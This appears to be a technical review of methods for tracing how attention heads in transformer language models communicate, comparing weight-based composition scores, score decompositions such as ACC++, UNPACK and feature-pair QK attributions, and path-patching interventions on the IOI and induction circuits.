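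A high score can also reflect a property of one head rather than a specific link between two. On the projection kernel, heads 4.7 and 4.11 score high as K-composition senders with many receivers. The match between 4.11 and the induction heads is therefore weaker evidence of a specific link, because 4.11 may write in directions that most later heads read. Head 4.7 mainly attends to its own position, so it rewrites information already there. As Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge, a later head could get the same information from the residual stream without 4.7.

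### Scoring every pair against chance

*The Communication Map* kept the original composition score and applied it to whole models. It covers seven, from GPT-2 small to Pythia 6.9B, and compares every pair of heads with the scores that random rotations would produce. The average under rotation is 1/d, and the paper derives the exact variance as well, so each pair gets a z-score:

z = (C² − 1/d) / √Var(C²)

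If the heads' directions were unrelated, about 2% of pairs would lie more than two standard deviations above the average and about 2% would lie more than two below it. A randomly initialised GPT-2 small matches this. The trained model doesn't:

| Route in GPT-2 small | Above chance | Within two standard deviations | Below chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | 55% | 11% | 34% |
| Queries | 61% | 12% | 27% |
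| Values | 25% | 10% | 65% |

In each model, between 70% and 89% of head pairs are far from chance, averaged over the three routes. Pairs below chance are closer to perpendicular than random heads would be. These pairs are especially common for V-composition in all seven models, and the paper does not establish why.

Such numbers can't identify links, because almost half of all pairs in GPT-2 small are significantly above chance. Statistical significance is also a poor guide to size here. The paper gives a z-score of 15.7 for heads 4.7 and 8.10, and reports that a perpendicular pair with the same gains would score −36. These two figures imply a C of about 0.043, compared with 0.036 for chance. The chance distribution is so narrow that this difference of 0.007 is overwhelming evidence that the heads aren't randomly oriented, but the difference may have no practical importance.

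Training can also align heads that don't communicate. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the spaces used by every combination of query, key, value and output weights. Queries paired with queries were furthest from their random reference. Heads only read from the residual stream through their queries, so this overlap can't carry information between them. However, a head that writes to the parts of the stream that many heads read will score above chance with all of them, including any it doesn't communicate with.

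A model can depend heavily on shared directions. *The Communication Map* identified the ten directions that a model's heads, embeddings and output weights have most in common, then deleted the two most closely tied to token position from the stream at every layer. This removed 82–96% of the gain from repeated text in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. Predictions on ordinary text also got much worse, which suggests that the models use the same directions for many other purposes.

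The timing of alignment during training might help separate real links from this general overlap. In Pythia 160M, 61% of pairs were already above chance for K-composition after 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and almost none were below it. A working link can appear in more distinct stages. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model without MLPs and saw previous-token heads form in one stage and induction heads in the next. A sharp rise in a particular pair's composition score between two such stages would be better evidence of a link than a high z-score at the end of training.

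### Selecting links and ablating a community

To pick out individual links, *The Communication Map* compares each pair of heads with other trained pairs of the same type and the same distance in layers, and selects those far above the median. In GPT-2 small, this selects 1,051 of 28,512 possible links. The paper sets its false discovery rate at 5%, but "false" means that a pair is no more than typical for its kind, so a selected link can still be one that no input uses. Using the mean and standard deviation instead of measures that resist outliers would remove 61% of the selected links.

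The paper then grouped heads with many selected links between them into communities. One community of 30 heads in GPT-2 small contains all five induction heads and two of the three name-mover heads. As mentioned earlier, ablating these 30 heads did far more damage than ablating the five induction heads alone. The table shows the share of the gain from repeated text that each ablation removed in the six models tested. A figure above 100% means the ablated model predicted the repeated half of the text worse than the first half.

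| Model | Heads in community (share of all heads) | Five induction heads ablated | Community ablated | Same number of outside heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 (21%) | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 (12%) | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 (26%) | 3.6% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 (22%) | 63.7% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 25 (17%) | 60.0% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
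| Pythia 2.8B | 443 (43%) | 41.3% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

GPT-2 medium is the most convincing case, because the community is small, the control has almost no effect, and removing the five induction heads alone has little effect. In Pythia 2.8B the community is nearly half of the model, so we would expect removing it to do harm. GPT-Neo is so fragile that removing random heads also causes most of the damage, and the paper doesn't count it as evidence.

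The comparison with random heads is too easy to pass because this community was chosen for ablation on the grounds that it contained the induction heads, which were bound to matter. A fairer test leaves those heads in place and removes only the other 25. In GPT-2 small, this destroyed 72.9% of the gain, while removing the most damaging of five random sets of 25 destroyed 3.5%. So analyzing the weights also identified other heads that induction needs.

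They did not show which of those heads are linked. Ablating only head 4.11, the top-ranked sender to every induction head, removed just 1.9% of the gain. Ablating the other 24 heads removed 13.5%, but ablating all 25 removed 72.9%, far more than the sum of the two. Some of the 24 can probably supply the information about previous tokens when 4.11 is missing, or produce the same answer another way.

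The paper also tested the score more directly, though with MLP neurons rather than attention heads as senders. It ranked the neurons of GPT-2 small by their total squared score with the five induction heads. Ablating the top 100 removed less than 1% of the gain. Ablating the top 1,000 removed 19.5%, compared with a median of 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. In Pythia 160M, ablating the top 1,000 removed 37.1%, compared with 5.1% for random neurons, but did much more damage to performance on ordinary text. The ranking therefore contains information about which senders matter, but the effect appears only when hundreds are ablated.

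### Whether gains should count

The two papers from 2026 give opposite answers to this question. *The Communication Map* argues for counting gains because a direction in a receiver's keys has no effect unless some query matches it. In the QK matrix, an unmatched direction has a gain near zero, so it adds almost nothing to the composition score. The projection kernel uses the key weights without the query weights and counts that direction in full. It also can't distinguish heads that share one key matrix, as groups of heads do in Qwen2, even when their queries are quite different.

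Yamagiwa and colleagues object that gains make the composition score sensitive to how one writes down the weights. Standard preprocessing, which simplifies the weights without changing the model's predictions, changed the scores substantially. Experimenters can limit this problem by using the same preprocessing throughout.

Their other objection of this kind is less persuasive. Stretching the receiver's matrix along some direction and shrinking the sender's by the same factor changes the composition score but leaves the product of the matrices the same. However, it also changes the projection kernel. Suppose the sender writes along (1, 1) and the receiver reads along (1, 0), which gives a squared cosine of 0.5. Multiplying the receiver's first coordinate by 10 and dividing the sender's by 10 gives (10, 0) and (0.1, 1). Their dot product is still 1, but the squared cosine is now about 0.01.

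Ignoring gains has a clearer advantage in models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the QK matrix is different for each distance between tokens. Merullo and colleagues name this dependence on distance as a limitation of their method. *The Communication Map* computes scores for the Pythia models from W_Qᵀ W_K, which is exact only when a token attends to itself. The rotation changes the gains but not the directions that the keys read from the stream, so the projection kernel is the same at every distance.

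Much of the disagreement goes away when the sender's and receiver's gains are considered separately. The receiver's gains determine how much a given vector in the stream changes its attention scores, which is a good reason to count them. The sender's gains determine how much it writes in each direction when its input is random, but real input isn't random. For example, if a sender has 99% of its squared gain in one direction and 1% in another, and the receiver reads only the second, C² is 0.01. But if the sender's input on some task always makes it write only in the second direction, the receiver reads everything the sender writes.

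Merullo and colleagues score each part of a sender separately, keeping the receiver's gains and dropping the sender's. They found that the S-inhibition heads' strongest parts were nearly useless to head 9.9, which supports dropping the sender's gains, at least for this one Q-composition link. Yamagiwa and colleagues did not include these part scores in their comparison of measures. An experimenter has to run the model to learn how much of each part a sender writes, and can then use the same singular vectors to trace a link on a single prompt.

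### Channels without traffic

A head can have the highest weight-based score as a sender and still contribute almost nothing to the receiver's behavior on a given task. When Merullo and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for unknown senders to name-mover head 9.9, the best-matching part of head 8.3 scored higher than that of any other head, including the S-inhibition heads. Artificially scaling that part changed how 9.9 divided its attention between the two names, so 8.3 can influence 9.9 through it. But removing this part lowered the inhibition score on IOI sentences by less than 0.01, so it contributes almost nothing to 9.9's choice between the names on the task for which researchers know 9.9 best.

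The channel may carry information on other text. Head 8.3 tends to attend to words that could plausibly come next. After "I am reading the", it gave an earlier "book" a weight of about 35%, while nouns that didn't fit the verb got about 5%. Merullo and colleagues therefore guessed that it passes 9.9 information about which words to copy. They took passages from the web on which 8.3 was highly active and added its output direction, multiplied by −1,000, to the stream. Head 9.9's attention to the word that 8.3 had attended to rose from 9% to 12% on average, but the rise was not consistent across passages. Because the added vector was so large and artificial, even a consistent rise would have confirmed only that 9.9 can respond to this direction. To test for transmission, one would remove 8.3's normal output from 9.9's queries on the same passages and check whether attention to those words falls.

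## Evidence from decomposing what the receiving head reads

To measure how much head 8.3 sends to name-mover head 9.9 on an IOI prompt, an experimenter can record the vector that 8.3 writes and calculate how much it adds to 9.9's attention score. This can't be calculated from the weights alone, because what 8.3 writes depends on the prompt. One run of the model is enough to do this for every sender.

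### One term for each sender

Let aⱼ(c) be the vector that component c writes at position j, counting the embedding as a component, so that xⱼ = Σ_c aⱼ(c). The attention score xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ is bilinear, which means that it is linear in either vector when the other stays fixed. With the query fixed, it splits into one term per component:

sᵢⱼ = Σ_c xᵢᵀ W_QK aⱼ(c)

With the key fixed, it splits by what each component writes at the other position:

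sᵢⱼ = Σ_c aᵢ(c)ᵀ W_QK xⱼ

The first split measures K-composition, the second measures Q-composition, and both are exact. Each term is the amount the score would fall if the experimenter deleted that component's output from the key (or the query) and changed nothing else. A term that differs between keys is therefore evidence of transmission, but only relative to a sender that writes nothing. This comparison has the same weakness as ablation to zero, because a head that writes the same vector on every prompt can get as large a term as a head that passes on information specific to the prompt.

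The terms also aren't shares of a single whole. Suppose only one coordinate matters, with a value of 3 in the query and 4 in the key, so the score is 12. Heads A and B supply 3 and 1 of the key, while heads C and D supply 2 and 1 of the query. Splitting the score by key gives 9 for A and 3 for B. Splitting it by query gives 8 for C and 4 for D. Each split adds up to 12, so the four terms add up to 24. A's term of 9 doesn't mean that A is responsible for three quarters of the score, because deleting C's output would also remove two thirds of it.

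Layer normalisation complicates the formula because it makes each term depend on the size of the whole stream. Chen and colleagues handle this by dividing each component's output by the divisor recorded for the whole stream, so that the terms add up again. But actually removing a large output would change the divisor, and the terms don't account for this.

Some models, including GPT-2, also add a constant vector (a bias) to every query and another to every key. The key bias shifts all of a query's scores equally, so it has no effect after softmax. The query bias, b_Q, adds b_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ to the score. This term depends only on the key, so it makes the head favour certain keys whatever the query contains. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found an example in Claude Haiku 3.5. On a multiple-choice question, the query bias of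 some heads interacted with a feature for correct answers, so these heads seem to favour correct answers regardless of the query.

With rotary position embeddings, the split is still exact for any one pair of positions, but an analysis of the QK matrix at one distance between tokens doesn't carry over to another. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by applying the rotation to the stream vectors first, so that each head needs only one matrix. The drawback is that the same vector, written at two different positions, may look different in the analysis.

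An exact split still leaves too many links. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small reads from 118 components, and nearly all of them contribute something. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) inspected the terms directly and found that most earlier heads write at least a little into the directions that any given receiver reads. The methods below differ mainly in how they select the terms that matter.

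### Attention-causal communication

Franco and Crovella split the score a second way, using the singular value decomposition of the receiver's QK matrix. In GPT-2 small this gives 64 pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key, and each pair adds its own term to the score. They discarded as noise the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less. If the terms are 5, 3, 1, −1 and −2, the noise is 1, −1 and −2, and the signal is 5 and 3. On IOI prompts, 20 or fewer of the 64 pairs usually remained, and often only two or three. They could then search for senders in a few directions instead of 64. However, the rule always counts negative terms as noise, so it discards any direction that lowers attention to the token in question.

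Franco and Crovella's next method, attention-causal communication (ACC), appeared in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025). Their poster on it, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines the problem as a counterfactual. When a head attends from one token to another, the task is to find the fewest earlier components and directions such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written in those directions.

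Softmax is nonlinear, which makes it hard to divide an attention weight among the senders. ACC replaces the weight with "relative attention", which is the score of the chosen key minus the average score of the other keys. This difference is linear, so it splits exactly among the senders. If a key gets more than an equal share of the attention, its relative attention is positive.

Relative attention can give credit to senders that have almost no effect on the attention weights. Suppose three keys have scores of 6, 5 and −10. The first has a weight of 0.73 and a relative attention of 8.5. If a sender lowers the third score to −40, the first key's relative attention rises to 23.5, and the sender is credited with the increase of 15. The first key's weight is still 0.73, because the third key was already getting almost no attention.

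ACC++, the revised method from Franco and colleagues, works with the attention weight itself:

1. Choose a receiver and a pair of positions, such as head 9.9 attending from the last token to "Mary".
2. Split the stream into the outputs of the earlier components, either at the position that the head attends from or at the positions it can attend to.
3. Project every output onto every singular direction of the receiver's QK matrix. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has 118 × 64 = 7,552 of them.
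4. Calculate what each candidate adds to the score of every key. The candidates together add up to the exact scores.
5. Rank the candidates by their effect on the chosen attention weight.
6. Remove them in that order, recalculating the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold.

The threshold is k/n, where n is the number of positions the head can see and k is between 1.5 and 2.5. If the head spread its attention evenly, each position would get 1/n. The candidates removed by the end become links in the trace. The method starts from the components that directly raise the score of the model's answer, then repeats the procedure for every head it reaches.

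The ranking in step 5 uses integrated gradients, a general method for dividing an output between inputs. It multiplies all the scores by a number t that rises from 0, where all keys are equal, to 1, where the scores have their real values. Along the way it adds up each candidate's effect on the weight:

credit = ∫₀¹ Aⱼ(t) (cⱼ − Σₘ Aₘ(t) cₘ) dt

Here cₘ is what the candidate adds to the score of key m, j is the chosen key, and A(t) is the attention pattern at point t on the path. A candidate that adds the same amount to every key's score gets no credit. The sender that pushed an ignored key from −10 to −40 still gets some credit, because that key still receives some attention at small values of t. The sender's share falls from 64% of the relative attention to about 27% of the credit. Since ACC++ doesn't later check whether each removed candidate was needed, a candidate like this can end up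 in the trace.

If two senders each supply enough of a signal to keep the receiver's attention weight high, ablating either one alone changes little. ACC++ avoids this problem by removing candidates cumulatively until the weight falls below a threshold. However, this stopping rule can also omit candidates arbitrarily. Suppose a head can attend to ten positions, so that k = 2.5 gives a threshold of 0.25. One key scores 4 points higher than the other nine, which have equal scores, and four candidates contribute 1.5, 1.3, 0.6 and 0.6 of that lead. If the largest contributions are removed first, the weight is about 0.27 after two removals and 0.17 after three, so ACC++ stops and omits one of the two candidates that contribute 0.6.

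| Candidates removed | Remaining lead | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 0.86 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.58 |
| 1.5 and 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.27 |
| 1.5, 1.3 and one of 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.17 |

The procedure stops there, so it reports a link for only one of the two candidates that contribute 0.6 each. A missing link in an ACC++ trace is therefore weak evidence that no information passed between the heads.

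ACC++ traces are much smaller than ACC traces. The table shows the average number of links per prompt in the IOI task, a task that requires the right gendered pronoun, and the greater-than task, which requires a year later than a given year. The Gemma comparison did not include the greater-than task.

| Task | Method | Gemma-2 2B | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | ACC | 7,086 | 639 | 354 |
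| IOI | ACC++ | 215 | 154 | 147 |
| Gender pronoun | ACC | 806 | 263 | 132 |
| Gender pronoun | ACC++ | 7 | 28 | 52 |
| Greater-than | ACC | – | 594 | 177 |
| Greater-than | ACC++ | – | 81 | 88 |

The smaller traces agree with circuits from earlier patching studies about as well as the larger ones do, which suggests that many of the discarded links were spurious. But some of the reduction may come from ACC++ stopping sooner. ACC selects contributions that account for all of the relative attention, so removing them would leave the key with no more than an equal share. ACC++ stops once removing the selected contributions would bring the weight down to 2.5 times an equal share or less, and Franco and colleagues note that higher thresholds give smaller graphs.

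### What an ACC++ link establishes

An ACC++ trace supports the claim that, on one prompt, a head would not have attended so strongly to a particular token without a given set of contributions. A single contribution in the set may matter little by itself. For links through keys, the method removes a candidate contribution at every position the head can attend to, so the link may reflect what the sending head wrote at a competing token instead of at the one that received the strong attention.

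This claim covers only the attention weight. If the receiver attended elsewhere, the model's performance might not change, because another head might do the same job or the newly attended token might contain the same information. Franco and colleagues therefore separately ablated some of the signals from the traces. IOI performance changed substantially, while ablating random signals had much weaker effects. The edited residual stream vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the originals, so the effect is unlikely to come from pushing the model into an abnormal state. These ablations are good evidence that the model uses the signals in the IOI task, which the traces alone could not show.

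The traces can also show that a receiving head reads different signals on different prompts. Franco and colleagues compared IOI prompts in which the correct answer is the first name with those in which it is the second. In GPT-2 small, name-mover head 9.9 appeared in both circuits, but the combined signals arriving at its query in the two circuits had a negative cosine similarity. When the correct answer came second, S-inhibition head 8.6 wrote a signal at the last token that an automated system labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Four other heads wrote the same signal at the correct name, and 9.9 attended there because the signals at the two positions matched. This fits the earlier finding that reversing the sign of a signal from S-inhibition head 8.10 makes 9.9 avoid the other name.

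The labels are less certain than the links. A language model wrote each label from text examples where the signal was strong, and a language model also judged the labels. The labels passed a statistical test against random text for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

ACC++ includes MLPs as senders but doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write its signal. If one head affects another only through an MLP between them, the trace stops at the MLP.

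### Tracing credit backward with UNPACK

UNPACK, the method from Chen and colleagues, continues through MLPs. It builds on their measure of how much a sender's contributions vary across keys, which picks out senders that can change the attention pattern. To find whole routes, UNPACK starts with a component's contribution to the model's answer and passes this "credit" back through the network:

1. At a head, divide the credit between the positions it attended to, according to what each contributed to its output.
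2. At each position, divide the credit again between the earlier components whose outputs the head read. A third goes through keys, a third through queries and a third through values.
3. At an MLP, divide the credit between its neurons, then between the components that activated each neuron.
4. Repeat until all the credit reaches the token embeddings.

The tracing can start at any head and show which senders feed it. Chen and colleagues used this method to look for the known links of the IOI circuit on 100 prompts. For each receiver, they ranked the earlier heads by credit within one route. The table shows how often a head of each type was in the top 100, with the median rank of the highest-ranked head of that type in brackets.

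| Receiver and route | S-inhibition | Induction | Duplicate-token | Previous-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover heads, queries | **100% (1)** | 63% (4) | 5% (18) | 56% (10) |
| S-inhibition heads, values | – | **96% (2)** | **95% (1)** | 21% (10) |
| Induction heads, keys | – | 3% (21) | 10% (8) | **98% (3)** |

Wang and colleagues had described the links in bold, and UNPACK found each of them in at least 95% of tracings. The median ranks of 1 to 3 are stronger evidence than a place in the top 100, which is easy to reach. Most of the other types did much worse on the same route. The ranking left out heads in layer 0, so it could not test the link from duplicate-token head 0.1.

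The result depends on which routes one traces. When Chen and colleagues traced credit to the input tokens through keys alone, "Mary" got more credit than the first "John" on 55–78% of prompts, depending on the version of the method. When they traced all three routes (queries, keys and values), it did so on 99%. The lower share with keys alone is expected, because the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit act on queries and get their own information through values.

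UNPACK also doesn't measure whether a link runs mainly through keys, queries or values, because it gives each route a fixed third of the credit and then ranks the senders within it. One link that Wang and colleagues had not described scored as well as the known ones. Duplicate-token heads ranked first among senders to the induction heads' queries, and were in the top 100 in every tracing. They may affect what the induction heads attend to, or they may only write a lot at the second "John", where the induction heads form their queries. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the duplicate-token heads' output only where it feeds into those queries.

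The amounts of credit also depend on the choice of divisor. If two senders contribute 5 and −4 to a score, the total is 1, and dividing by it would give them 500% and −400% of the credit. To prevent this, UNPACK never divides by less than 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values. Here that minimum is 7.2, so the shares become 69% and −56%. In a test on ten prompts, "Mary" outranked the second "John" only half the time without this minimum. With multipliers from 0.2 to 2, "Mary" always ranked higher, but its average credit varied between 22% and 42%. The order of the senders is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages.

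Chen and colleagues name two problems that would matter more in an unfamiliar circuit. The first is that credit accumulates in MLPs and early heads because many paths run through them, whether or not they do anything specific to the task. Looking at one route at a time reduces this problem but creates the second, which is that the experimenter has to know in advance which route matters. When they ranked senders to the induction heads across all routes, the best duplicate-token head had a median rank of 2 and the best previous-token head a median rank of 4, so someone who didn't know about the induction circuit might have picked the wrong sender.

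A correct ranking of heads can still miss the largest input. On one prompt, the strongest path into the values of S-inhibition head 8.6 ran from the embedding of the second "John" through the first MLP, with no head in between. The next two strongest paths ran through induction heads 5.5 and 6.9.

### The knockout checks on UNPACK

Chen and colleagues compared their scores with interventions in the Pythia experiment described earlier. In a second version, they removed each component from the input of all later MLPs instead of all later attention layers. Within a layer, the average rank correlation between score and damage was 0.86–0.96 for MLPs, compared with 0.72–0.86 for attention. One likely reason is that changing an attention score affects the output only if the attention pattern changes too.

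These correlations probably overstate how well the scores separate typical components. Chen and colleagues used only five components from each layer, chosen to span the range of scores, and components with widely different scores are easier to rank than those with similar scores. The average over layers is also an average of correlations based on only five points each.

The knockouts tested the scores that UNPACK starts from, but not the credit it passes back along whole paths. None of them isolated one sender and one receiver, so the evidence for individual links in the IOI circuit is that UNPACK agrees with the earlier patching experiments. Chen and colleagues say that the method shows what the model computed on an input, not what it would compute if something changed. A single term in the exact split does predict how much the score would drop if the sender's output were removed from the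 key. The credit for a path can't be used this way because it depends on the fixed thirds and the floor.

### Splitting scores by pairs of features

ACC++ and UNPACK give each sender a number, but a number doesn't explain what the sender's message means to the receiver. QK attributions, the method from Kamath and colleagues, split the score by content instead. They start from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a stream vector as a sum of a few features plus an error. Writing the query position as a sum of features f with strengths αf, and the key position as a sum of features g with strengths βg, gives

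sᵢⱼ = Σ_f Σ_g αf βg (vfᵀ W_QK vg) + terms with a bias or an error

where vf and vg are the features' directions. If 50 features are active at each position, there are 2,500 pairs, and the researcher reads the largest ones. This is the kind of split that traced attention from "Ivory" to a Zambian feature.

In one case, Haiku 3.5 reads a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", and continues with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that two separate feature matches contributed to the attention to "Sue". A feature for "Mary" in the query matched a feature for "token after Mary" in the key, and a feature for the names of aunts and uncles in the query matched the same feature in the key. Pairing the query feature from one match with the key feature from the other contributed little. Splitting the attention score by sending head would have added the two matches together if the same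 head had written both key features.

A feature doesn't reveal which head wrote it, however. To connect features to heads, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to the influence of a feature at one position on a feature at another in the next layer. They call this the head's loading:

loading = αs αt (vtᵀ W_OV vs) Aᵢⱼ

Here s is the feature at the position the head attends to, t is the feature at the position where the head writes, and αs and αt are their strengths. Establishing a link between two heads requires both the loading, which shows that the earlier head helps produce a feature, and the QK attribution, which shows that the later head's score depends on that feature.

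They traced an induction circuit this way in a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again. One set of heads carries information about "Aunt" to "Sally". A second set, at the later "Aunt", attends to "Sally" partly because of a feature there for the names of aunts and uncles. They reduced that feature at "Sally" only where the second set computes its attention scores. The model then stopped completing the name with "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts instead. This is strong evidence that the second set reads the feature and that the answer depends on it. But the edit reduced the feature whichever component had written it, so it didn't test whether the first set was the source.

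Kamath and colleagues measured both attention and the answer in another experiment. Haiku 3.5 outputs "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. They found some heads that attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others that do so when they don't match. They then reduced a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of both sets of heads. Attention fell in the heads that detect a match and rose in the heads that detect a mismatch, and the answer changed to "no".

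The method's terms add up to the score only if they include the errors, and large errors can hide the cause of a feature. This happened when Kamath and colleagues tried to find out how the model recognises a correct multiple-choice answer. The method also explains only one score at a time, but a head may attend to a token mainly because something lowered the scores of other tokens. Kamath and colleagues don't yet have an automatic way to find such cases.

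### Whether a single head is the right unit

These methods make it easy to report links between individual heads, but a mechanism may not follow the boundaries between heads. To stop Haiku 3.5 from completing "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to edit roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They suspect self-repair, in which later heads started attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stopped. When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many edits. Self-repair therefore seems to explain why some of the edits were needed, but several heads still had the same function.

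Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, question more directly whether the attention head is the right unit. They split each weight matrix of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into many pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. They trained the pieces so that only a few are necessary on any input, and so that removing the others does little harm even when an adversary chooses which to remove. A piece can span several heads, because the query weights of all the heads in a layer form one large matrix. A single piece can therefore read one direction from the residual stream and change the queries of several heads at once.

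In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads. The behaviours that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed this way include attention to the previous token, which supplies the first half of the induction circuit. In another case, a piece of the query weights responds to certain linking verbs and combines with a piece of the key weights to detect "it" followed by such a verb. The model is small, and a different training objective might divide the weights differently, so the result doesn't establish that heads are the wrong unit in larger models.

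If several heads send the information together, the exact split can measure their combined effect because the terms add up. Suppose three previous-token heads each contribute 0.5 to one key's lead over a single competitor. Removing one head lowers the key's weight only from 0.82 to 0.73, but removing all three lowers it to 0.50. An experimenter who applies a cutoff to each head separately may discard all three and miss the effect that adding their terms first would show.

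Receiving heads that perform the same function are harder to combine. Each has its own softmax, so the same change in score may shift one head's attention and leave another's almost unaffected. The experimenter must compute the change in each head's attention pattern and multiply it by what that head would carry before adding the results.

A single head can also do several unrelated jobs, like the early head in Haiku 3.5 with three separate behaviours. The link between two heads on one kind of text may therefore be unrelated to the link between the same two heads on another. ACC++ and QK attributions report the directions or features involved, which helps distinguish these links.

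## Evidence from interventions on the path between two heads

Splitting an attention score into terms shows how much lower the score would be without a given sender, but not how the model's output would change. Path patching tests this directly. The experimenter changes only what one head sends to another and measures the effect on the output. Wang and colleagues introduced the method to find the IOI circuit, so most of what researchers treat as known about that circuit depends on it.

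### Path patching in four runs

The experimenter needs a clean prompt and a contrasting one. For IOI, the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The contrasting prompt has the same wording but three unrelated names, so no name repeats and there is no reason to avoid either of the first two. To test whether S-inhibition head 8.6 affects name-mover head 9.9 through its query, the experimenter runs the model four times:

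1. Run the contrasting prompt and record the output of 8.6.
2. Run the clean prompt and record the output of every head.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace the output of 8.6 with the one from step 1 and hold all other heads at their outputs from step 2. Recompute the MLPs and layer normalisation. Record the query that 9.9 now computes at the last token.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, changing only the query of 9.9 to the one from step 3. Let everything after it respond normally, and compare the logit difference with its usual value.

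Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 blocks indirect routes between the two heads. When the sender is 7.9, for example, its output can't affect 9.9 by changing what 8.6 writes. In step 4 the sender's output is back to normal, so the other components that read it are unaffected. To test a link through keys or values, the experimenter records and replaces those instead of the query.

Wang and colleagues patched the path from each earlier head to the queries of the name-mover heads and averaged the effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Patching from four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) caused a significant drop in the logit difference. When the researchers patched all four at once, the name-mover heads attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". This change in attention is evidence that the four heads pass information to the name-mover heads, and the drop in the logit difference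 is evidence that the information affects the model's output.

"Interpretability in the Wild" didn't test the name-mover heads' keys and values the way it tested their queries. It argues that the values mostly copy the token, and that the key at "Mary" probably contains little about the task because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence. Both assumptions are plausible, but the search would have missed any head that sends information through those keys or values.

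Testing each route separately can reveal effects that ablating a whole head would hide. For example, duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 raise the logit difference through the values of the S-inhibition heads but lower it through their keys. Ablating a duplicate-token head would combine these two effects with its effects through every other component that reads its output.

UNPACK gave the duplicate-token heads high credit as senders to the induction heads' queries. But Wang and colleagues had already applied path patching to those queries at the second "John" and found no significant effect on the logit difference from any head. The credit may therefore reflect how much the duplicate-token heads write at that position. However, Wang and colleagues measured only the final output, so the duplicate-token heads could still change the queries in a way that doesn't affect the answer.

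### What counts as a direct link

Any two heads in different layers of GPT-2 small have at least one MLP between them. Wang and colleagues recomputed these MLPs in step 3, so their "direct" links include routes through MLPs but not through other heads. Freezing the MLPs would restrict the measurement to what the receiver reads from the sender's output vector.

The two definitions can give opposite results. Suppose a sender raises a receiver's score for "Mary" by 2, while an MLP between them responds to the same vector by lowering that score by 2. Patching the sender then changes the score by 2 if the MLP is frozen, but has no effect if the MLP is recomputed. In another model, the sender's vector might affect the receiver only after an MLP converts it into a direction that the receiver reads, so the link would appear only with the MLP recomputed.

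Whether the MLPs are frozen could matter in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well after they removed any single MLP except the first, but couldn't do it after they removed all the later ones together. They didn't report how the links between heads would change with the MLPs frozen. Running step 3 both ways would show how much of each link depends on MLPs, but it would take two more runs per link.

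The two-layer IOI model that Adhikari trained has no MLPs or layer normalisation, and only one sender and one receiver, so the ablations described earlier each isolate a single route. Removing the query route made the model fail on all 60 of the task's possible sequences, removing the value route made it fail on 56, and removing the key route made it fail on 16.

This is strong evidence that the second head depends on the first, mostly through queries and values. It is weaker evidence about what the first head communicates, because subtracting its whole output also removes any part that is the same for every sequence. Substituting the first head's output from a sequence with the names in another order would keep that part and change only what depends on the order. This model learned these links, but the task does not require them, since Adhikari's one-layer model with two heads solved it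 perfectly without any composition.

### Patching everything except the proposed path

Wang and colleagues patched the link they were testing and looked for a change in the output. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, instead patched every path that a hypothesis treats as unimportant, which should leave the output unchanged if the hypothesis is correct.

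To do this, they give each path its own copy of the input. Take a small network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to the stream. Its output is

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

In a normal run, all four x's are the same input. Setting only x₃ to a contrasting input changes what f₀ sends to f₁ without changing f₀'s direct contribution to the output.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied path patching to a two-layer model without MLPs, in which head 0.0 is a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 are induction heads. Patching all paths through the two induction heads produced an average absolute change in loss of 0.702 per token. A hypothesis about which paths matter explains 0% of what the induction heads do if patching the paths it calls unimportant produces a change this large, and 100% if patching them produces no change.

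In the simple account of induction, the values and queries come straight from the token embeddings, and the keys come from the previous-token head. The researchers tested these three claims separately and then together. After that, they also let the induction heads read what other first-layer heads had copied from the relevant token.

| What the induction heads can read | Values | Queries | Keys | All three |
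|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sources in the simple account | 64% | 49% | 53% | 28% |
| Also other first-layer heads, for the relevant token | 86% | 73% | 56% | 49% |

So the previous-token head does supply information to the keys, but it is far from their only source. Head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens, which suggested that the induction heads match more than one token. Letting the queries and keys draw on three tokens raised the total to 55%.

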